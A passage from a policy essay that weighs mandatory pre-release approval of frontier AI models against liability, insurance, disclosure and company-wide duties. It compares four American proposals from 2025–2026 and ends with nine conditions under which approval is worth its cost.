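Legislators could answer that they are regulating what a model can do, such as break into a computer, and not the opinions it expresses. They could also reduce the conflict by controlling the sale of a product instead of its marketing, as AI Now suggests. Both approaches work better for a paid service that runs agents than for weights published for free. Until a court rules, the objection still stands in the United States for published weights, which are also the hardest kind of release to reverse.

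### Liability, disclosure, insurance and duties on the company

Carpenter and Ezell note that libertarian critics would rely on tort liability, self-regulation and existing duties of care. Approval and lawsuits already coexist in medicine, so an argument for one of these tools does not necessarily count against approval.

Liability's main weakness is that a bankrupt company cannot pay, and legal scholars have tried to fix this. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes extra damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster. If a court had decided that the attack on Hugging Face could easily have been far worse, it could have made OpenAI pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. This would give developers a reason to care about catastrophes while they still had money to lose. But courts could award these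 damages only after a smaller accident, and the worst failure may happen without one.

Insurance can make developers pay each year for the risk of a distant accident. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. An AI insurer could likewise hire auditors and charge careful developers less. But Halden would gain from the $200 million safeguards in the earlier example only if its policy covered at least $35 billion. The insurance system that Congress created for American nuclear plants has about $16 billion available after an accident, even with contributions from the whole industry. Insurers also need to estimate the risk, so they face much the same problem with tests as an approving office does.

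Legislators could also place duties on the whole company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating companies according to features such as their spending on AI research, rather than the computing power used to train each model. A developer would then have to manage security, internal use and warnings from staff properly at all times, even with no release planned, and nobody would have to decide when a changed model counts as new.

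| Alternative | What it does that approval cannot | What it leaves undone | Replace or complement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensates victims and penalises dangers that officials missed | Cannot stop an irreversible step | Replaces approval for harm that money can repair; otherwise complements it |
| Compulsory disclosure | Lets researchers, customers and rivals find problems nobody asked officials to look for | Readers cannot make the developer act | Complements approval, and can start first |
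| Audit with insurance | Puts a price on risk and rewards gradual improvement | Covers only losses that insurers can estimate and pay | Replaces approval for moderate risks |
| Duties on the company | Covers daily conduct between releases | Does not settle whether one model is safe | Complements approval |

In November 2026, Amodei publicly supported regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. The Halden example suggests this would be true for a very large disaster, but liability may well be enough for smaller harms.

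### What the American proposals would require

Two texts from members of Congress and two plans from developers set out what the United States might require. Of the four, only Anthropic's plan would let the government refuse a model for doing badly in tests.

| Proposal | What developers must do before release | Can officials refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in federal testing, and supply code, data and weights on request | Only if the developer does not comply | Senate bill, introduced 29 September 2025 |
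| Great American AI Act | Hire a licensed auditor, whose advice they may ignore | No | Discussion draft, released June 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Submit the most capable models for government evaluation, once the testing centre is ready | No | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | Submit models above a computing threshold to qualified outside testers | Yes, and they can reverse a release | Company proposal, June 2026 |

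The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, would place the testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the minimum fine would be less than 2 per cent of daily revenue. Officials could also request a developer's code, data and weights, according to Kwon and Casper. To comply, a developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over what officials request, but its model would not have to pass the tests.

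Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft includes a duty to report incidents, which Khan calls the area of broadest agreement between the draft and OpenAI's blueprint. Khan warns that this agreement may hide disagreement about what counts as an incident. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable attack.

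OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to requiring approval without actually requiring it. The federal testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The public would learn far more from this than from the White House's unpublished framework. Khan still judges that "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory" under this plan, because a developer could release a model against the evaluators' warning, and neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo a catastrophe.

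The blueprint would also let a developer release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Suppose the centre could finish eight evaluations a year and developers submitted twenty. Twelve models would be released without a completed evaluation, and that share would grow as the industry sped up. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also asks why OpenAI wants a new industry of certified private assessors when only about five companies need assessing, a number that government staff could handle.

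The timing of federal preemption also matters. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan fears that legislators would cancel the state laws quickly, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, Amodei's November essay treats federal law mainly as a minimum that states may exceed.

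None of the four had become law by early December 2026. The Senate bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh notes in the follow-up, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. President Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him.

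### When approval is worth its cost

The arguments for and against approval suggest nine conditions that a legislator can check before requiring it for a given step:

- The step could badly harm people outside the company, and neither a recall nor a payment could put the harm right.
- The developer could not pay for the worst outcome, and no insurer would cover it.
- Competition would stop a careful developer from waiting long enough by itself.
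- Tests can separate dangerous models from safe ones well enough that the harm prevented outweighs the benefits delayed. If they cannot, money for better tests should come before a veto.
- The review is short compared with the months for which a model stays current, and officials must count the cost of delay.
- The rule covers every developer that could cause the harm, or the country's lead over foreign rivals is longer than the total delay.
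- Small developers get help with fees and quick decisions, and the largest developers do not write the tests.
- The law names the risks that justify refusal, requires published reasons and allows a quick appeal to someone outside the office.
- Liability and disclosure duties continue after approval.
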